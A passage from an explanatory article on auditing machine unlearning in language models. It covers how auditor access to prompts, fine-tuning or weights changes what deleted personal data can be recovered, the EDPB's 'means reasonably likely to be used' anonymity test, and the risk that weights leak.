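| Service that fine-tunes the model for customers | Also train the model on chosen data | Also relearning |
| Published weights | Read and change everything | All of these, and audits of embeddings and activations |

What outsiders already know also matters. If a company published the original model before someone asked for deletion, anyone may have a copy, and unlearning a later version doesn't remove the information from those copies.

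A company that hosts a model has the weights, so it can run internal audits even if its customers can't. It has good reason to do so, since Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually revealed at least as much as prompts the auditors hadn't thought of. Dorna and colleagues recommend such tests for a final check before deployment, because they require access to the weights and extra computation. If the model failed an internal audit, that would not prove that customers can extract the information, but the company would learn that the model's safety depends on nobody finding the right prompt.

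Giving an auditor more access makes the verdict stricter only if the audit has controls. Without them, for example, a company that relied on soft tokens tuned towards a known answer would reject even a model retrained on data that excluded that answer.

### "Means reasonably likely to be used"

European data protection law contains a similar idea. The General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, and whether information is anonymous depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which advises national regulators on how to interpret the regulation, applied this test to AI models trained on personal data in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). Whether a model is anonymous and whether a developer has met one person's deletion request are separate questions, but both depend on who could get the data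 out and how.

According to the opinion, personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone extracts personal data directly from it and that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider the training data, the context of the release, the additional information someone might have, the cost and time of obtaining that information, and the available technology. They may expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can examine by unknown methods, and an internal one that only employees can use.

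The opinion tells regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as queries, so a text-only audit covers only part of what they should consider. It also notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make queries less revealing without reducing the risk of direct extraction. Unlearning methods that leave the weights unchanged have the same weakness. It adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. A developer who reports that plain questions recovered nothing has therefore shown little about whether inverse decoding or fine-tuning would recover the information.

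The likelihood of recovering information must also be insignificant for every person in the training data. Most audits report averages, which can hide a person whose data is fully exposed. If an audit recovers one insurance number out of 100, the 1% success rate looks small, but that person's number has been exposed. Privacy audits should therefore report the worst cases alongside the average and include people with unusual records.

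The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on which the board invited comments until 30 October 2026, would develop the test further. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* (2026) explains that the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. Applied to models, this could mean that an unlearned model is anonymous for a customer who can only send prompts but not for the company that hosts it. An audit report would then have to give a separate result for each kind of user.

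### Weights that leak or come out later

The main objection to auditing a hosted model only with prompts is that its weights may not stay private. Thieves may steal them, an employee may leak them, or the company may publish them after replacing the model with a newer one. Che and colleagues include leaked models among the cases that need internal audits, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider unintended reuse or disclosure. Information such as a blood type stays sensitive for a lifetime, so even a small yearly risk adds up. A 2% chance of a leak each year would add up to an 18% chance over ten years.

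For now, holding every hosted model to the standard for published weights would often leave retraining as the only acceptable answer to a deletion request. Under the internal audits of Che and colleagues, no method kept accuracy near chance while preserving the model's general abilities. Hu and colleagues likewise found that the settings that resisted recovery tended to damage the model. Later methods such as that of Xiao and colleagues resist relearning better, but nobody has shown that they withstand every internal audit.

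How strict to be therefore depends partly on how likely the weights are to be leaked or published. No audit of the model can measure that likelihood, because it depends on the company's security, its plans for the model and the number of people with access. A company that relies on a text-only audit should state that its verdict holds only while the weights stay private, and should keep the results of its internal audits so that it knows what a leak would expose. It needs to audit the model again with full access before publishing the weights, because it can't remove information from copies that other people have already downloaded.
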